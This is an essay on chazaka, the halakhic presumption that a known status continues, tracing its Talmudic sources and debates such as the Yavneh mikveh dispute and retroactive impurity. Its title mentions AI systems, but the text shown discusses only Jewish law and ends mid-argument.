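# Chazaka: the presumption in Jewish law that things stay as they were, and its use as a default for AI systems

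## What does it mean to presume that a status continues?

In halakha, Jewish religious law, a chazaka is a presumption, something people treat as true without proof until they learn otherwise. Presumptions apply in matters of ritual, family life and money, and the most basic is that things stay as they were. For example, a cook has a pot of lentils that she knows to be kosher, meaning permitted under Jewish dietary law, and she leaves it unattended for an hour. Something forbidden could have fallen in while she was away. She may still eat the lentils, because they keep their last known status until she learns of a change.

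The Hebrew name for this rule is *chazaka de-me'ikara*, roughly "presumption of continuing status". According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *How Does Chazaka Operate?*, when the present status of something is unknown, one extends the last known status until someone proves that it has changed. The rule can forbid as well as permit. An animal is forbidden as food while it is alive, since the Torah (the first five books of the Bible) bars eating flesh from a living creature. Rav Huna, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, ruled that the animal keeps this forbidden status after its death until one knows how it was slaughtered. After a proper slaughter, the meat is presumed permitted until one learns of a disqualifying defect. Greene (2026), in *Khullin 9-10 What is presumptive status חָזָקָה in Jewish law?*, notes that Rav Huna's position became the accepted law. Two people who know equally little about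 a piece of meat can therefore get opposite answers, depending on what they last knew for certain.

Strictly speaking, the cook may not be in doubt. In *Lesson 32*, an essay on the logic of the rule, Rabbi Michael Avraham distinguishes doubts that have a cause from mere possibilities. If every imaginable possibility counted, he argues, no one could be sure that the palm branch he holds on the festival of Sukkot is a palm branch, or that a man is his father's son. The presumption of continuing status matters mainly when something has happened to raise the question, as when a person immerses in a ritual pool and then hears that the pool may have been invalid.

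The doubt must also concern the facts. Several later authorities refuse to apply the presumption when everyone knows what happened and the doubt is about what the law is. The commentary *Mishneh LaMelekh* argues that an object's earlier status cannot reveal what Moses was taught at Sinai. Avraham finds this reason awkward, since a person's earlier status does not reveal what happened in the ritual pool either. One answer he offers is that a doubt about facts can be settled for the one person or object concerned, whereas a doubt about the law arises again in the next case, where there may be no earlier status to presume.

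### The texts behind the rule

The oldest layer is the Mishnah, a collection of rulings and disputes that Rabbi Judah the Prince edited around the year 200. In *The Birth of Doubt*, Halbertal looks for the origin of the rabbinic study of uncertainty in instructions about purity, lineage and marriage, money, and forbidden food found in the Mishnah and related early works.

The arguments in the Babylonian Talmud start from the Mishnah. Gabbay and Koppel (2011), in *Uncertainty Rules in Talmudic Reasoning*, date the Talmud's compilation to between the second and seventh centuries. They stress that it is a running record of arguments, some of them imaginary, rather than a code, so readers have to infer its general principles. It also preserves many *baraitot*, teachings from the Mishnah's period that were not included in the Mishnah.

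Medieval commentators did much of the inferring. Rashi, in eleventh-century France, explained the Talmud phrase by phrase. His successors over the next two centuries wrote the Tosafot, glosses that compare distant passages and try to reconcile them. Other jurists wrote codes, which give the rulings without most of the argument. The two most important are Maimonides' *Mishneh Torah*, from the twelfth century, and Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Arukh*, from the sixteenth. Later analysts asked what kind of rule a presumption is. Scholars still debate two of their books on doubt, Aryeh Leib Heller's *Shev Shema'tata* (1804) and Shimon Shkop's *Sha'arei Yosher* (1928).

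### Purity, food and the default for doubt

Many of the standard cases concern ritual impurity, a legal state rather than physical dirt. A person or object enters it by, for example, touching a corpse, and it bars contact with the Temple and with sacred food. It is usually removed by immersion in a *mikveh*, a pool that is valid only if it holds at least forty *se'ah* of water, several hundred litres. The sacred food in most of the cases is *teruma*, the priests' share of the produce. Priests must keep it pure and burn it if it becomes impure. Koppel (2017), in *Probabilistic Foundations of Rabbinic Methods for Resolving Uncertainty*, discusses whether a batch of priestly dough must be burned for this reason. Wrongly ruling food impure destroys good food, while wrongly ruling it pure lets a priest eat something forbidden.

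A *treifa* is an animal with a fatal defect, such as a perforated stomach. Its meat is forbidden even if the slaughter was flawless. Such defects are often internal, so a butcher may find one only when he opens the carcass, or may never look for one.

The rabbis call an unresolved question a *safek*, or doubt, and have default rules for it. If the doubt concerns biblical law (commands they trace to the Torah), one acts strictly and treats the doubtful thing as forbidden. If it concerns a rule the rabbis enacted, one acts leniently. Doubts about impurity follow a separate scheme, strict in a private place and lenient in a public one.

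The presumption of continuing status differs from the strict default mainly when the last known status was "permitted". The strict default would then forbid the thing, while the presumption permits it. When the last known status was "forbidden", both rules usually give the same answer. Avraham finds this point in Nahmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, who thought that only the lenient use of the presumption was surprising enough to need a source. The source given in the Talmud is a verse about a priest who quarantines a house with a leprous mark.

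### One word, six meanings

The word *chazaka* comes from a root that means taking hold. The Jewish Encyclopedia's entry *Ḥazaḳah* starts with the sense closest to that root, taking possession of property. In this sense, a chazaka is an act that transfers ownership. A buyer, for example, takes ownership of a field by putting up a fence around it.

A second meaning concerns proof of ownership. Someone who has used land for three years without protest from the previous owner, and who says he bought it, does not have to produce the deed. The rabbis chose three years because people do not take care of their documents for longer than that. Use alone is not enough, so a man who says only that he moved in because nobody else claimed the land gains no right to it, however long he stays. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Chazaka Upon Tashmimishin* explains that three years of behaving like an owner, with no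 complaint from anyone, indicate that the claim of purchase is true. Both meanings belong to the law of sale and land title and can be set aside here.

The remaining four are presumptions in the ordinary English sense. One is the presumption of continuing status, as with the lentils. Another is the behavioural presumption, a generalisation about what people do or would never do. One such presumption is that no one pays a debt before it is due, so a borrower who says he paid early needs proof. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *80a* covers both when it defines chazaka as a presumption either that a situation fits the general norm or that a known state of affairs has lasted.

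A presumption by repetition, by contrast, creates a new status when the same event happens several times. The classic case is an ox that gores. Its owner pays half the damage for the early gorings. After three, the ox counts as a habitual gorer, and the owner's liability rises.

The presumption of fitness is harder to classify. It holds that a person is law-abiding and of sound lineage unless there is reason to think otherwise. Avraham reports that many authorities treat it as a continuing status, so that a person who was fit at birth, or on reaching adulthood, is presumed to remain so. Others treat it as an estimate of human nature, since an ordinary person is probably decent. Only the second reading requires a claim about how people generally behave.

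The Talmud uses the same word for these different meanings. The Steinsaltz Center's *Ketubot Daf 75b* gives an example from a passage on marriage contracts, with the main commentaries. A husband wants to annul his marriage because his wife has physical blemishes. He can prove that she had them after the betrothal, the first and already binding stage of a Jewish marriage, but he cannot prove that she had them before it. The rabbis count two chazakot against him. The first is that her body was unblemished to begin with, so one presumes that it still was at the betrothal. The second is that no one drinks from a cup without first examining it, so the husband must have made inquiries before the wedding and accepted what he learned. The first rests on the earlier state of one woman's body and the second on how bridegrooms generally behave, so someone could accept either one and reject the other.

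### Physical status and legal status

Commentators distinguish two kinds of status that can be presumed to continue. Physical status (*chazakat ha-guf*, "the presumption of the body") is a bodily or material fact. Legal status (*chazakat ha-din*) is a label the law attaches to a person or thing, such as "impure" or "forbidden".

The usual example of physical status is a woman last known to be a virgin. In a case from the Mishnah, printed in Hadran's *Ketubot 12*, a man marries and finds that his wife is not a virgin. She says she was raped after the betrothal. He says it happened before, so he agreed to the marriage under a mistaken belief. The sum in her marriage contract depends on who is right. Rabban Gamliel and Rabbi Eliezer believe her, and Rabbi Yehoshua does not. One reason the Talmud suggests for Rabban Gamliel's view is the presumption that her earlier status continued. On this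 reasoning, the husband's bare assertion that she was no longer a virgin at the betrothal is not enough to displace that status.

A person last known to be impure, for example, is presumed to keep that legal status. Hadran's *Chullin 10* describes someone who immerses in a mikveh, comes out, and later finds on his body a substance that would have kept the water from his skin. If the substance was there during the immersion, the immersion was invalid. He has been handling the same substance all day since, so it could easily have got on him afterwards. The immersion still does not count unless he can say he is sure that nothing was on him beforehand. The rabbis reason that he was impure before, so one leaves him impure and supposes that he did not immerse properly. The presumption continues a ruling about him, since no examination of his body could find the impurity.

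One can often describe the same case either way. Suppose people have been immersing in a mikveh that was full when someone measured it, and its volume then comes into doubt. One may presume that the water is still there and conclude that the people are pure. Or one may keep ruling that people who immerse there become pure, without presuming anything about the water. Yeshivat Har Etzion's essay on how chazaka operates uses this example to show that the rule, as usually stated, doesn't specify whether it preserves the physical fact or the legal ruling.

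When a presumption about physical status conflicts with one about legal status, the Tosafot hold that the physical one is stronger. Their case concerns a skin disease that makes a person impure if a white patch appears before white hair grows in it, but not if the hair came first. When nobody knows the order, most of the rabbis declare the man impure, and Rabbi Yehoshua declares him pure. According to the Tosafot, this man was already impure from an earlier lesion when the new doubt arose, and that lesion has since healed. His last known legal status is therefore "impure", while his body was last known to be free of the new disease. On this reading, Rabbi Yehoshua rules by the man's physical status. The original ruling does not mention an earlier lesion. The Tosafot add it because otherwise there would be no reason not to presume the man pure, and the majority's strict ruling would make no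 sense.

### Other ways of settling a doubt

People rely on a presumption when they lack evidence, and the best evidence is testimony. Courts generally require two witnesses, but one is enough for ritual questions, so a slaughterer's own word about the state of his knife is accepted. The Jewish Encyclopedia ranks presumption below evidence, and a presumption that evidence refutes no longer counts at all. A presumption can matter again when the evidence cancels out. Aspaqlaria's *Halakhah and Phenomenology* points out that the earlier status still counts if two pairs of witnesses contradict each other.

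Another tool is majority (*rov*), the rule that one treats a doubtful case like most cases of its kind. The Talmud ties it to a phrase in Exodus 23:2 about inclining after the majority. If someone finds a piece of meat in the street of a town with ten butchers, nine of them kosher, one may treat the meat as kosher. That conclusion is based on where the meat probably came from, whereas the presumption of continuing status is based only on what the thing was before. In most views, majority takes precedence when the two conflict.

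The computer scientist Moshe Koppel (2003), in *Resolving Uncertainty*, sorts these rules by strength. The strongest dispel a doubt, so people proceed as if it had never arisen. With others, such as the majority of butchers, people decide the case but acknowledge that it was doubtful. The weakest are defaults, which break ties when no more substantive rule is available. His typical example of a default is the presumption of continuing status. Avraham would rank this presumption somewhat higher. In his account, a known earlier status is itself a legal reason for a decision, so a person who has that reason never has to use the ordinary rules for doubt.

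Disputes over money need a different default, because being strict with one party means being lenient with the other. The claimant must bring proof, and until he does, the money stays with whoever holds it. Rav Ashi, one of the last great Talmudic rabbis, thought this rule needed no biblical verse, since the person with the complaint should be the one to act on it, just as a person in pain goes to the doctor.

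This rule can conflict with the presumption of continuing status, as it does in the marriage dispute. The wife's earlier physical status supports her, but she is claiming money that her husband holds. The Talmudic rabbi Rava used this conflict to explain why Rabbi Yehoshua rules against the wife but follows the presumption of the body in the skin disease case. On Rava's account, Rabbi Yehoshua accepts that presumption except where it conflicts with someone's possession of money. Koppel also allows that possession may be more than a default. But he notes that Rabban Gamliel seems to have ranked the presumption of the body above possession. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, there is no fixed rule for such conflicts, and the court has to decide which presumption is stronger in each case.

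## Where does the rule come from, and what justifies it?

Rav Huna ruled that an animal stays forbidden after its death until one knows how it was slaughtered. He was assuming that an earlier status continues. Later in the same discussion, in the Talmudic tractate Chullin, the rabbis ask for the basis of this assumption. They debate an answer drawn from the laws of the leprous house in Leviticus 14.

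*Tzara'at*, usually but poorly translated as "leprosy", was an affliction that could appear on people, clothing and the walls of houses. An owner who sees a suspicious mark on his wall reports it to a priest. The priest has the house emptied before he goes in, so that its contents do not become impure. If he finds greenish or reddish depressions that appear deeper than the wall, he goes out to the entrance and quarantines the house for seven days, then returns to inspect it again.

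In Leviticus, a priest inspects a mark inside a house, then goes outside to impose the quarantine. The quarantine is valid only if the mark still meets a minimum size. Rabbi Yonatan, a third-century rabbi in the Land of Israel, noticed that the mark could shrink below that size while the priest was walking to the door. Since the priest imposes the quarantine without going back to check, Rabbi Yonatan concluded that the priest may treat the mark as unchanged.

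Rav Acha bar Yaakov, a later Babylonian rabbi, objected that the priest might walk out backwards, watching the mark as he leaves. He would then need no presumption that it stayed the same.

In Hadran's text of the debate, Abaye, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, gives two replies. The first is that the verse requires the priest to "go out", and walking backwards is not going out. The second is that if the mark is behind the door, the priest loses sight of it whichever way he faces, and he cannot open a window to see it because the Mishnah forbids opening windows in a dark house to inspect a mark. Rava rejected both replies. He argued that Leviticus also describes the High Priest as going out on Yom Kippur, when he backs out of the Holy of Holies facing the Ark, and that the ban on opening windows applies only until someone has established that there is a mark.

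Newman (2018), in *Chullin 9-15*, explains a further difficulty that the Tosafot noticed. Elsewhere in the Talmud, a person who enters a leprous house backwards does not become impure, so walking in backwards apparently does not count as entering. The Tosafot answered that people normally enter a place facing forwards but may well leave it backwards, as a student does when leaving his teacher.

The hardest text for Rav Acha is a baraita about where the priest should stand when he declares the quarantine. He should be outside, beside the lintel, but the quarantine is still valid if he declares it from his own house, where he cannot see the mark. Rav Acha answers, in the translation on Sefaria, that a row of men could stand between the two houses, each telling the next that the mark has not changed. The debate ends there without anyone refuting him. His reading is possible but strained, because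 Leviticus mentions neither a priest walking backwards nor a row of messengers, and the baraita requires neither.

### Which came first, the rule or the verse?

Avraham reports that medieval commentators disagreed about Rav Acha's position. Rashi and Rabbenu Gershom thought he rejected the presumption entirely, while Nahmanides, Rashba and Ran thought he accepted it and rejected only this proof. If he accepted it, he needed some other basis for it. Some proposed an oral law given to Moses at Sinai, but Avraham finds this forced because Rav Acha never mentions one. Avraham suggests instead that Rav Acha considered the presumption common sense that needed no verse. Rav Acha did not object to this type of proof in general, since in the next discussion he offers his own biblical proof for the majority rule, based on the two goats of Yom Kippur.

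The verse also fits poorly with Nahmanides's view that only the lenient use of the presumption needed a source. In the case of the leprous house, the presumption leads to a strict ruling, because it treats the mark as still full size and the house as impure. Avraham replies that the rabbis' question makes sense only if the house would otherwise have been pure. The presumption therefore does change the outcome, as it does in lenient cases. This partly answers the difficulty, but the verse still shows a prior status overriding a lenient default, and Nahmanides needed a source for one overriding a strict default.

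The rule is probably older than its proof from Leviticus. Rabbi Yonatan lived after Rabbi Judah edited the Mishnah, and the Mishnah already applies the presumption without citing Leviticus. For example, if someone slaughters a dying animal, the meat is permitted only if the animal moves in a way that shows it was still alive. If the animal was previously healthy, no such sign is needed. The Jewish Encyclopedia, in the text on StudyLight, describes the argument from the leprous house as an attempt to find a biblical basis for the principle, as the Talmud generally does. Newman argues from the same passage that if the rabbis looked for a source in the Torah, they must have regarded the presumption as Torah law. Both may be right, since people could have followed the rule, and believed it to be biblical, long before anyone connected it with this verse.

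Halbertal asks the broader question of why the early rabbis made rules for doubt at all. He finds no directives for uncertain cases in the Apocrypha, the Dead Sea Scrolls, Philo or Josephus. The Hebrew Bible has a few, but they cover specific situations. One is the ritual for a wife whose husband suspects her of adultery, which leaves the decision to God. The Mishnah and its companion collection from the same period, the Tosefta, have rules for doubt in every area of law.

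Halbertal explains the change by contrasting the rabbis with the sects of the time. A strict group can avoid most doubts by keeping to itself. The Dead Sea sect ate communally, and Halbertal conjectures that its members could not eat anything prepared outside the group. The rabbis wanted observant people to be able to live among others and buy food in an ordinary market. A farmer owed roughly a fifth of his crop in priestly gifts and tithes, and a buyer could not know whether he had set them aside. After the destruction of the Temple, the buyer had to give up only about 1 percent, though the rabbis could have made him set aside the full amount again. On this account, the presumption of continuing status has a similar purpose, because it limits how much people have to investigate before they can act.

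Berman (2021), in *How to Live Communally Amidst Doubts*, thinks Halbertal makes the break with the Bible too sharp. He points out that the ritual for the suspected wife is already a law about doubt, and that the Dead Sea sect knew the same biblical texts as the rabbis but chose a stricter policy. The two disagree mostly in degree, since Halbertal mentions the ritual himself and claims only that the Bible offers no general guidance. Halbertal's case is weaker where it depends on silence, because the sect may have had rules for doubt that have not survived.

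### Maimonides: possibilities have no end

The Mishnah gives its own justification for the presumption in a discussion of nazirites. A nazirite vows for a time not to drink wine, cut his hair or come into contact with the dead. If he becomes impure from a corpse, he normally has to start again. An exception, which the rabbis traced to Sinai, applies if nobody knew about the corpse and the nazirite learns of it only after completing his vow and shaving.

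Mishnah Nazir 9:2 applies this exception to a man who goes down into a pool in a cave, where someone later finds a corpse. If the corpse was floating at the mouth of the cave, the man is impure. If it was sunk in the floor, a man who was pure and went in only to cool off is still pure, while a man who went in to purify himself from corpse impurity is still impure. The Mishnah's reason is that each keeps the status he had, "for there are grounds for the matter".

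Commentators disagreed about what this phrase adds. Obadiah of Bartenura, in the fifteenth century, thought it explained only why the exception for unknown corpses helps people who were pure and not people who were already impure. *Tosafot Yom Tov*, a seventeenth-century commentary, objects that on this reading the phrase merely repeats what the Mishnah has just said. It prefers Maimonides' reading of the phrase as a defence of the presumption itself. He wrote that "the issue would continue without end if we were to follow possibilities". Once a state of affairs is established, it should stand until something clear removes it. If one "perhaps" could unsettle a ruling, another could unsettle the next, and nobody could decide anything.

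This argument has earlier versions. Halbertal cites the Mishnah's rules for removing leavened food from a house before Passover. After searching a room, one need not worry that a weasel has since dragged in bread from next door. Otherwise one would also have to worry about weasels going from courtyard to courtyard and from city to city, and "there is no end to this". But in this case nobody has seen a weasel, and as Halbertal notes, the argument stops a doubt from arising in the first place.

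In the cave, by contrast, someone has found a corpse, so the doubt has a real cause. Avraham therefore objects that Maimonides' argument seems to prove too little. It shows that people must ignore idle possibilities, but the ordinary rules for doubt can settle a case like this one. Under the strict default, for instance, the man who went in to cool off would count as impure. That might be inconvenient for him, but it is a definite answer and doesn't lead to endless further doubts. Avraham asks why the man's earlier purity should decide the matter instead.

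### A reason that is not evidence

One could reply that things usually do stay as they are. Uriel Segal (2024), in *Chazaka and Majority*, compares the presumption to Newton's first law of motion, by which a body keeps moving as it was unless a force acts on it, and to the natural assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow. Newman uses the same law, but only as a teaching aid, and warns that it is not the same as the presumption. The comparison suits the leprous house quite well, because a mark on a wall is unlikely to shrink much in the time it takes to reach the door. It does not suit the cave, because whether a man was pure yesterday has no bearing on whether he came into contact with a corpse today.

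Avraham accepts that the presumption provides no evidence in such cases, which is also the common view according to Yeshivat Har Etzion, but he denies that this makes it arbitrary. He distinguishes reasons to believe that something happened from legal reasons, which bear on what the law should do when nobody knows. His main example is the rule that disputed money stays with its holder. Rav Ashi accepted this rule without a verse, even though holding money does not show that one owns it. Avraham compares possession to the formal acts by which a buyer acquires property. The law treats such an act as a reason to give the buyer the property, and it can treat possession as a reason to let the holder keep it.

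This matters in practice on the festival of Sukkot, when a person must use a palm branch that belongs to him. In Avraham's view, someone who keeps a disputed branch only because the other claimant could not prove his case may use it for the ritual, since the law regards it as fully his. If the burden of proof were just a way of coping with doubt, the branch would only possibly be his.

Avraham explains the presumption of continuing status in the same way. Changing a status requires a reason, and without one the status stands, even if the chance that it has changed is fifty percent. This principle is enough to keep the strict default from applying. He thinks Maimonides must have had something like this in mind, though he admits that Maimonides does not say so explicitly.

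The reply shows that a rule without evidence need not be arbitrary, but it does less to explain why the law should prefer stability to caution, particularly when a mistake would mean eating forbidden food. Halbertal's work suggests that this is partly because the rabbis did not regard forbidden food as a kind of poison. If they had, he argues, they would not have permitted it on the basis of a presumption that adds no information. The Talmud is stricter about real danger. If someone leaves a vessel of water and finds it just as he left it, he may presume that it is still pure. But if he leaves drinking water uncovered long enough for a snake to come out, drink from it and return to its hole, nobody may drink it. The rabbis conclude that "danger is more severe than prohibition".

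Berman doubts that one can infer this much about the rabbis' beliefs. He suggests that they may have thought impurity was harmful in itself and still let social needs override the harm. Either way, the case for the presumption depends partly on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### From a mark on a wall to a legal label

Rabbi Yonatan's proof, even if accepted, concerns a physical fact, the size of a mark. Later authorities disagreed about whether it also shows that a legal status such as "impure" is presumed to continue. Two collections of rulings and analysis, *Chut HaMeshulash* and *Chelkat Yoav*, argue that it does not, because the presumption about legal status is weaker and one cannot derive a weaker presumption from a stronger one. Shimon Shkop agreed that it is weaker, because a presumption about physical status addresses the source of the doubt, while one about legal status only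 determines what people should do about the doubt. But he thought that once the Torah had introduced the idea that an earlier state can remove a doubt, there was no reason to restrict that idea to physical states.

Avraham reaches the same conclusion from his idea of legal reasons, which is that changing a legal label requires a reason, just as changing a judgment about the facts does. He thinks changing the label needs less justification, though, because it is a smaller change. The case of the cave supports his view, because the two men differ only in their legal status when they enter the water. Anyone who accepts Maimonides' reading of that passage has a source for presuming that legal status continues, and does not need to extend the verse about the house.

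Whether the presumption rests on a verse or a reason also affects how far one may extend it. Avi Harosh (2021), in *On the Definition of Chazaka*, holds that nobody would follow the presumption without the Torah's teaching, so one must keep closely to what the Torah taught. If Avraham is right, one can ask whether the reason for the rule applies to a new case.

Rav Huna's animal is a difficult case of this kind. The ban on eating flesh from a living creature stopped applying when the animal died, and if the slaughter was faulty, the meat is now forbidden for a different reason. Medieval authorities disagreed about whether the first prohibition can support a presumption of the second. Avraham sees why some said it can't. The animal's earlier state has certainly ended and only what replaced it is in doubt, so an argument for leaving things as they were has much less force.

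## When something is found changed, from what moment is it treated as changed?

People often know that something has changed but not when. Someone measures a mikveh on day 0 and finds the full forty se'ah. On day 10 a man with a severe impurity immerses in it, and afterwards he handles teruma. On day 30 someone measures the pool again and finds it short. Nobody checked it in between, so nobody knows whether it was valid when the man immersed. Similarly, an owner who parks a car in the morning and finds it gone at night doesn't know when it disappeared.

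Under the Mishnah's strict ruling, any pure food that people prepared after immersing in the pool is retroactively impure (English text in Schiffman 1998, *Mishnah Miqva'ot 2:2-4, 8:1*). Maimonides' code, translated in *Chapter Ten — Doubts Concerning Mikveh Validity*, specifies that this goes back to the last time someone measured the pool and found it full. Every immersion between day 0 and day 30 therefore fails, even one on day 1.

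This applies only to severe impurity. For lighter kinds, which the rabbis decreed (on someone who ate impure food, for example), the doubtful immersion counts. Rabbi Yose disagreed and held that anyone with the status of impurity, whatever the kind, keeps it until he has certainly become pure. Halbertal points out that this reason concerns the people and vessels that went into the pool, not the pool itself.

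The Mishnah adds that the ruling is the same in private and public places, although doubtful impurity in a public place is usually treated leniently. The Talmudic rabbis inferred that the Sages, the majority in the Mishnah, regarded this impurity as certain. The difference matters because priests burn teruma only if its impurity is certain. If the impurity is doubtful, they suspend the teruma, neither eating nor burning it.

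### The pool at Yavneh

Hadran's *Kiddushin 66* reports an actual case from the town of Yavneh. People had been immersing in a reservoir they presumed to be full, and when someone measured it, it was short of water. Rabbi Tarfon declared everything purified in it pure, arguing that the pool had the status of a full pool and should not be declared short because of a doubt. Rabbi Akiva declared those same things impure, arguing that the man who immersed had the status of an impure person and should not be declared pure because of a doubt.

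Both of them were applying the presumption of continuing status. When the man immersed on day 10, the pool was last known to be full and he was last known to be impure. But both statuses cannot have continued, because immersing in a full pool would have made him pure. The presumption doesn't determine which status to keep.

The two rabbis then argued by analogy. Suppose a priest is offering sacrifices when people learn that he is the son of a divorced woman, whom a priest may not marry. He is unfit to serve, but his past service remains valid. If they learn instead that he has a physical blemish, his past service is invalid. Rabbi Tarfon compared the pool to the first priest, and Rabbi Akiva to the second.

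Rabbi Akiva gave two reasons. First, one witness is enough to establish that a pool is short or that a priest is blemished, but it takes two to disqualify a priest as a divorced woman's son. Second, the defect is in the pool itself, as a blemish is in the priest himself, whereas a divorced woman's son is unfit because of someone else. Rabbi Tarfon conceded, telling Rabbi Akiva that parting from him was like parting from life.

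Rabbi Tarfon's analogy is also weak because the divorced woman's son was unfit from birth, so his case has no unknown date of change. Later rabbis derived the validity of his past service from verses such as God's promise of the priesthood to Pinehas "and his seed after him", which they took to include unfit descendants. An exemption based on particular verses is hard to extend to pools. Rabbi Akiva's analogy fits better because a short pool is physically different from a full one, as Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Samekh Vav, Part 3* explains. But it doesn't explain why we should assume the pool was already short on day 10.

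Halbertal quotes an older version of the dispute from the Tosefta, in which Rabbi Akiva talks about the pool rather than the man. Rabbi Akiva says the pool has the status of impurity until someone knows that it was pure. Halbertal takes this to mean that the pool's present condition extends into the past. Later scholars called this a presumption based on present status (*chazaka de-hashta*). One can therefore reach Rabbi Akiva's answer for day 10 either by projecting the shortage of day 30 backwards or by carrying the man's impurity of day 9 forwards.

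### Two factors against one

The fullest discussion of the pool is in the tractate Niddah, on menstrual impurity. A woman who finds menstrual blood is impure from then on, but she may have handled pure food earlier. Shammai held that this food stays pure. Hillel held that any food she touched since her last examination is impure, but only as a matter of doubt, so priests neither eat nor burn any teruma she touched in that time. Other rabbis took a middle position and went back at most twenty-four hours.

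In the Steinsaltz Center's *Niddah Daf 2b*, the rabbis ask why neither Shammai's view nor Hillel's matches the ruling on the pool. That ruling treats people as retroactively impure with certainty, whereas Hillel treats retroactive impurity only as a doubt and Shammai does not apply impurity retroactively at all.

The first answer is the same as Rabbi Akiva's. The man was impure, so he is presumed to be impure still, and we suppose that he did not immerse properly. Someone objects, as Rabbi Tarfon did, that we could equally presume the pool was still full. The reply is that "it is lacking before you", so its earlier fullness no longer carries the same weight. But the woman's blood is also before you. Her bleeding may have begun only now, but the pool may also have become short only now, so the present state does not distinguish the two cases.

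The rabbis next suggest that the changes happen at different speeds. Water trickles away, so the pool could have been short of water for a long time without anyone noticing. Rashi adds that the pool's status was weakening well before the second measurement. Bleeding, by contrast, seems to start at a particular moment. Someone objects that blood may also come bit by bit, and the rabbis drop this argument.

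Their final answer is that two factors count against the man who immersed, because the pool is short now and he was impure before. Only one counts against the food the woman touched. She is bleeding now, but the food was pure before, so leaving its status unchanged keeps it pure. The shortage on day 30 offsets the presumption that the pool was full on day 10, though it doesn't prove the pool was short then, and the man's own earlier status decides the matter.

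The Tosafot mention a case in which a change is not applied retroactively. A man who touches someone during the night and finds him dead in the morning is pure if he saw him alive the evening before. Both earlier statuses favour purity, since the person he touched was alive and he himself was pure. Hillel is stricter about the woman because, as Sefaria explains, her body is constantly changing, so she has no firm presumption of purity.

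The rabbis also use the idea of two factors more loosely. In Hadran's text of the next page, someone finds a dead creeping animal in an alley, and everything that was in the alley since it was last checked or swept becomes impure. To explain why Shammai would accept this, the rabbis say that such animals may come from the alley itself or from elsewhere, which is like having two factors. But these are two ways the carcass could have got there, not earlier statuses of the things that became impure.

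They also offer explanations of Shammai's view that do not depend on a presumption. One explanation is that a woman would have felt any earlier bleeding, and another is that the blood would have come out at once. If either is right, there is evidence about when the bleeding began, and the comparison with the pool raises no difficulty.

### How likely was it that the pool was full?

A calculation that is not in the Talmud helps show what kind of ruling this is. Suppose the pool was equally likely to fall below forty se'ah at any moment during the thirty days. The probability that it was still full on day 10 is the probability that it fell below forty se'ah in the last twenty days, which is 20/30, or 2/3. In general, the probability that it was still full on day *t* is 1 − *t*/30.

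The Sages nevertheless treat the man as definitely impure, and would do so even if he had immersed on day 1, when the probability that the pool was full is 29/30. Rabbi Tarfon's original ruling does not depend on the probability either, since he would have accepted an immersion on day 29, when it is only 1/30.

The numbers depend on the assumption, and a steady leak gives different ones. A pool that drops from 44 se'ah to 38 in thirty days loses 0.2 se'ah a day, so it reaches 40 on day 20 and was still full on day 10. If it drops from 41 to 35 at the same rate, it reaches 40 on day 5 and was short on day 10. Someone who knew both measurements could sometimes estimate the date, but the Mishnah does not require them.

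This fits Halbertal's view that the presumption adds no information and only guides people's conduct. "Definite" may describe only how people must treat the man and the food, so the Sages need not have thought the pool was probably short on day 10. They may also have considered likelihood elsewhere.

The rabbis' argument for certainty supports this reading. They compare the pool to the *sota*, a wife whose husband has warned her about a particular man and who then secludes herself with him. Nobody knows whether she committed adultery, but the Torah forbids her to her husband as if she had, until she undergoes the ritual for suspected wives. The law can therefore treat a matter as certain when the facts are unknown.

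### Rabbi Shimon and the barrel of wine

Rabbi Shimon, who reported the case at Yavneh, thought the pool raised only an ordinary doubt. In his view, the people who immersed are pure if the pool is in a public place, but priests suspend the teruma if it is in a private place.

Rabbi Shimon too can appeal to the *sota*, because her law applies only to what happens in private. The Sages answer that her law is limited to private places because nobody can be secluded in a public one, whereas a pool can be short anywhere. Even in private, Rabbi Shimon does not treat the impurity as certain, because the husband's warning and the wife's seclusion give some basis for suspecting her, while nothing comparable indicates that the pool was short at the time of the immersion.

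The rabbis suggest another argument for him, that the rules for leaving impurity should match the rules for entering it. Someone who may have touched an impure thing in a public place is pure, so someone who may have immersed properly in a public place should be pure too. The Sages reply that the first person starts out pure and the second starts out impure, and a doubt is not enough to change the status of either. This is probably their best argument, because it applies the same presumption in both cases and explains why the results differ.

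Rabbi Shimon's view also explains an otherwise puzzling ruling about wine. A man sets aside one barrel as teruma for his other barrels. He leaves the wine in place, mentally designates some of it as teruma whenever he drinks from the others, and tastes it now and then to check that it is still good. One day he finds it has turned to vinegar, which cannot serve as the teruma he intended. A baraita rules that for three days the matter is certain, and after that it is doubtful.

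Rashi reports a dispute about which three days these are. Rabbi Yochanan thought they were the three days after the last good tasting, when the barrel definitely still held wine. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi thought they were the three days before the discovery, when it definitely held vinegar, because wine takes at least that long to turn. If the owner tasted good wine on day 0 and found vinegar on day 30, Rabbi Yochanan would be certain about days 0 to 3 and Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi about days 27 to 30. They agree that day 10 is doubtful, so the owner must separate teruma again for what he drank that day.

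But two factors count against this owner as well, since the barrel now holds vinegar and his other wine was untithed before. That wine should therefore be definitely untithed, by the same reasoning as for the pool. Rabbi Chanina of Sura answers that the baraita follows Rabbi Shimon, who would call the pool doubtful too. In Hadran's *Kiddushin 79*, the rabbis accept that the Sages would consider the wine retroactively untithed. Rabbi Chanina's answer makes the rulings consistent, though the baraita as quoted does not name Rabbi Shimon.

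Halbertal mentions a similar dispute about produce that someone stores to cover future tithes and later finds missing. Rabbi Elazar said the owner must worry about twenty-four hours. Later rabbis disagreed about whether he meant the first twenty-four hours after the owner stores the produce or the last twenty-four before he discovers the loss. Halbertal finds the second reading more straightforward. On that reading, if the owner discovers the loss on day 30, a tithe he assigned on day 10 is still good. This is the opposite of the Sages' ruling on the pool, and Halbertal suggests that Rabbi Elazar might have agreed with Rabbi Tarfon.

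### Slow, sudden and expected changes

The speed of a change matters again in the Tosafot's comments on the proof from the leprous house, which the priest quarantines without rechecking the mark. The Tosafot ask whether this proves anything when there is a sign of change. They consider a priest who returns at the end of the week and finds that the mark has faded. Anyone who entered the house during the week is still impure.

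The mark is now too small, and the visitor was pure before entering. Both facts seem to favour purity. One might conclude, by analogy with the pool, that the mark was already too small when the priest left, so the quarantine was never valid and the visitor is pure.

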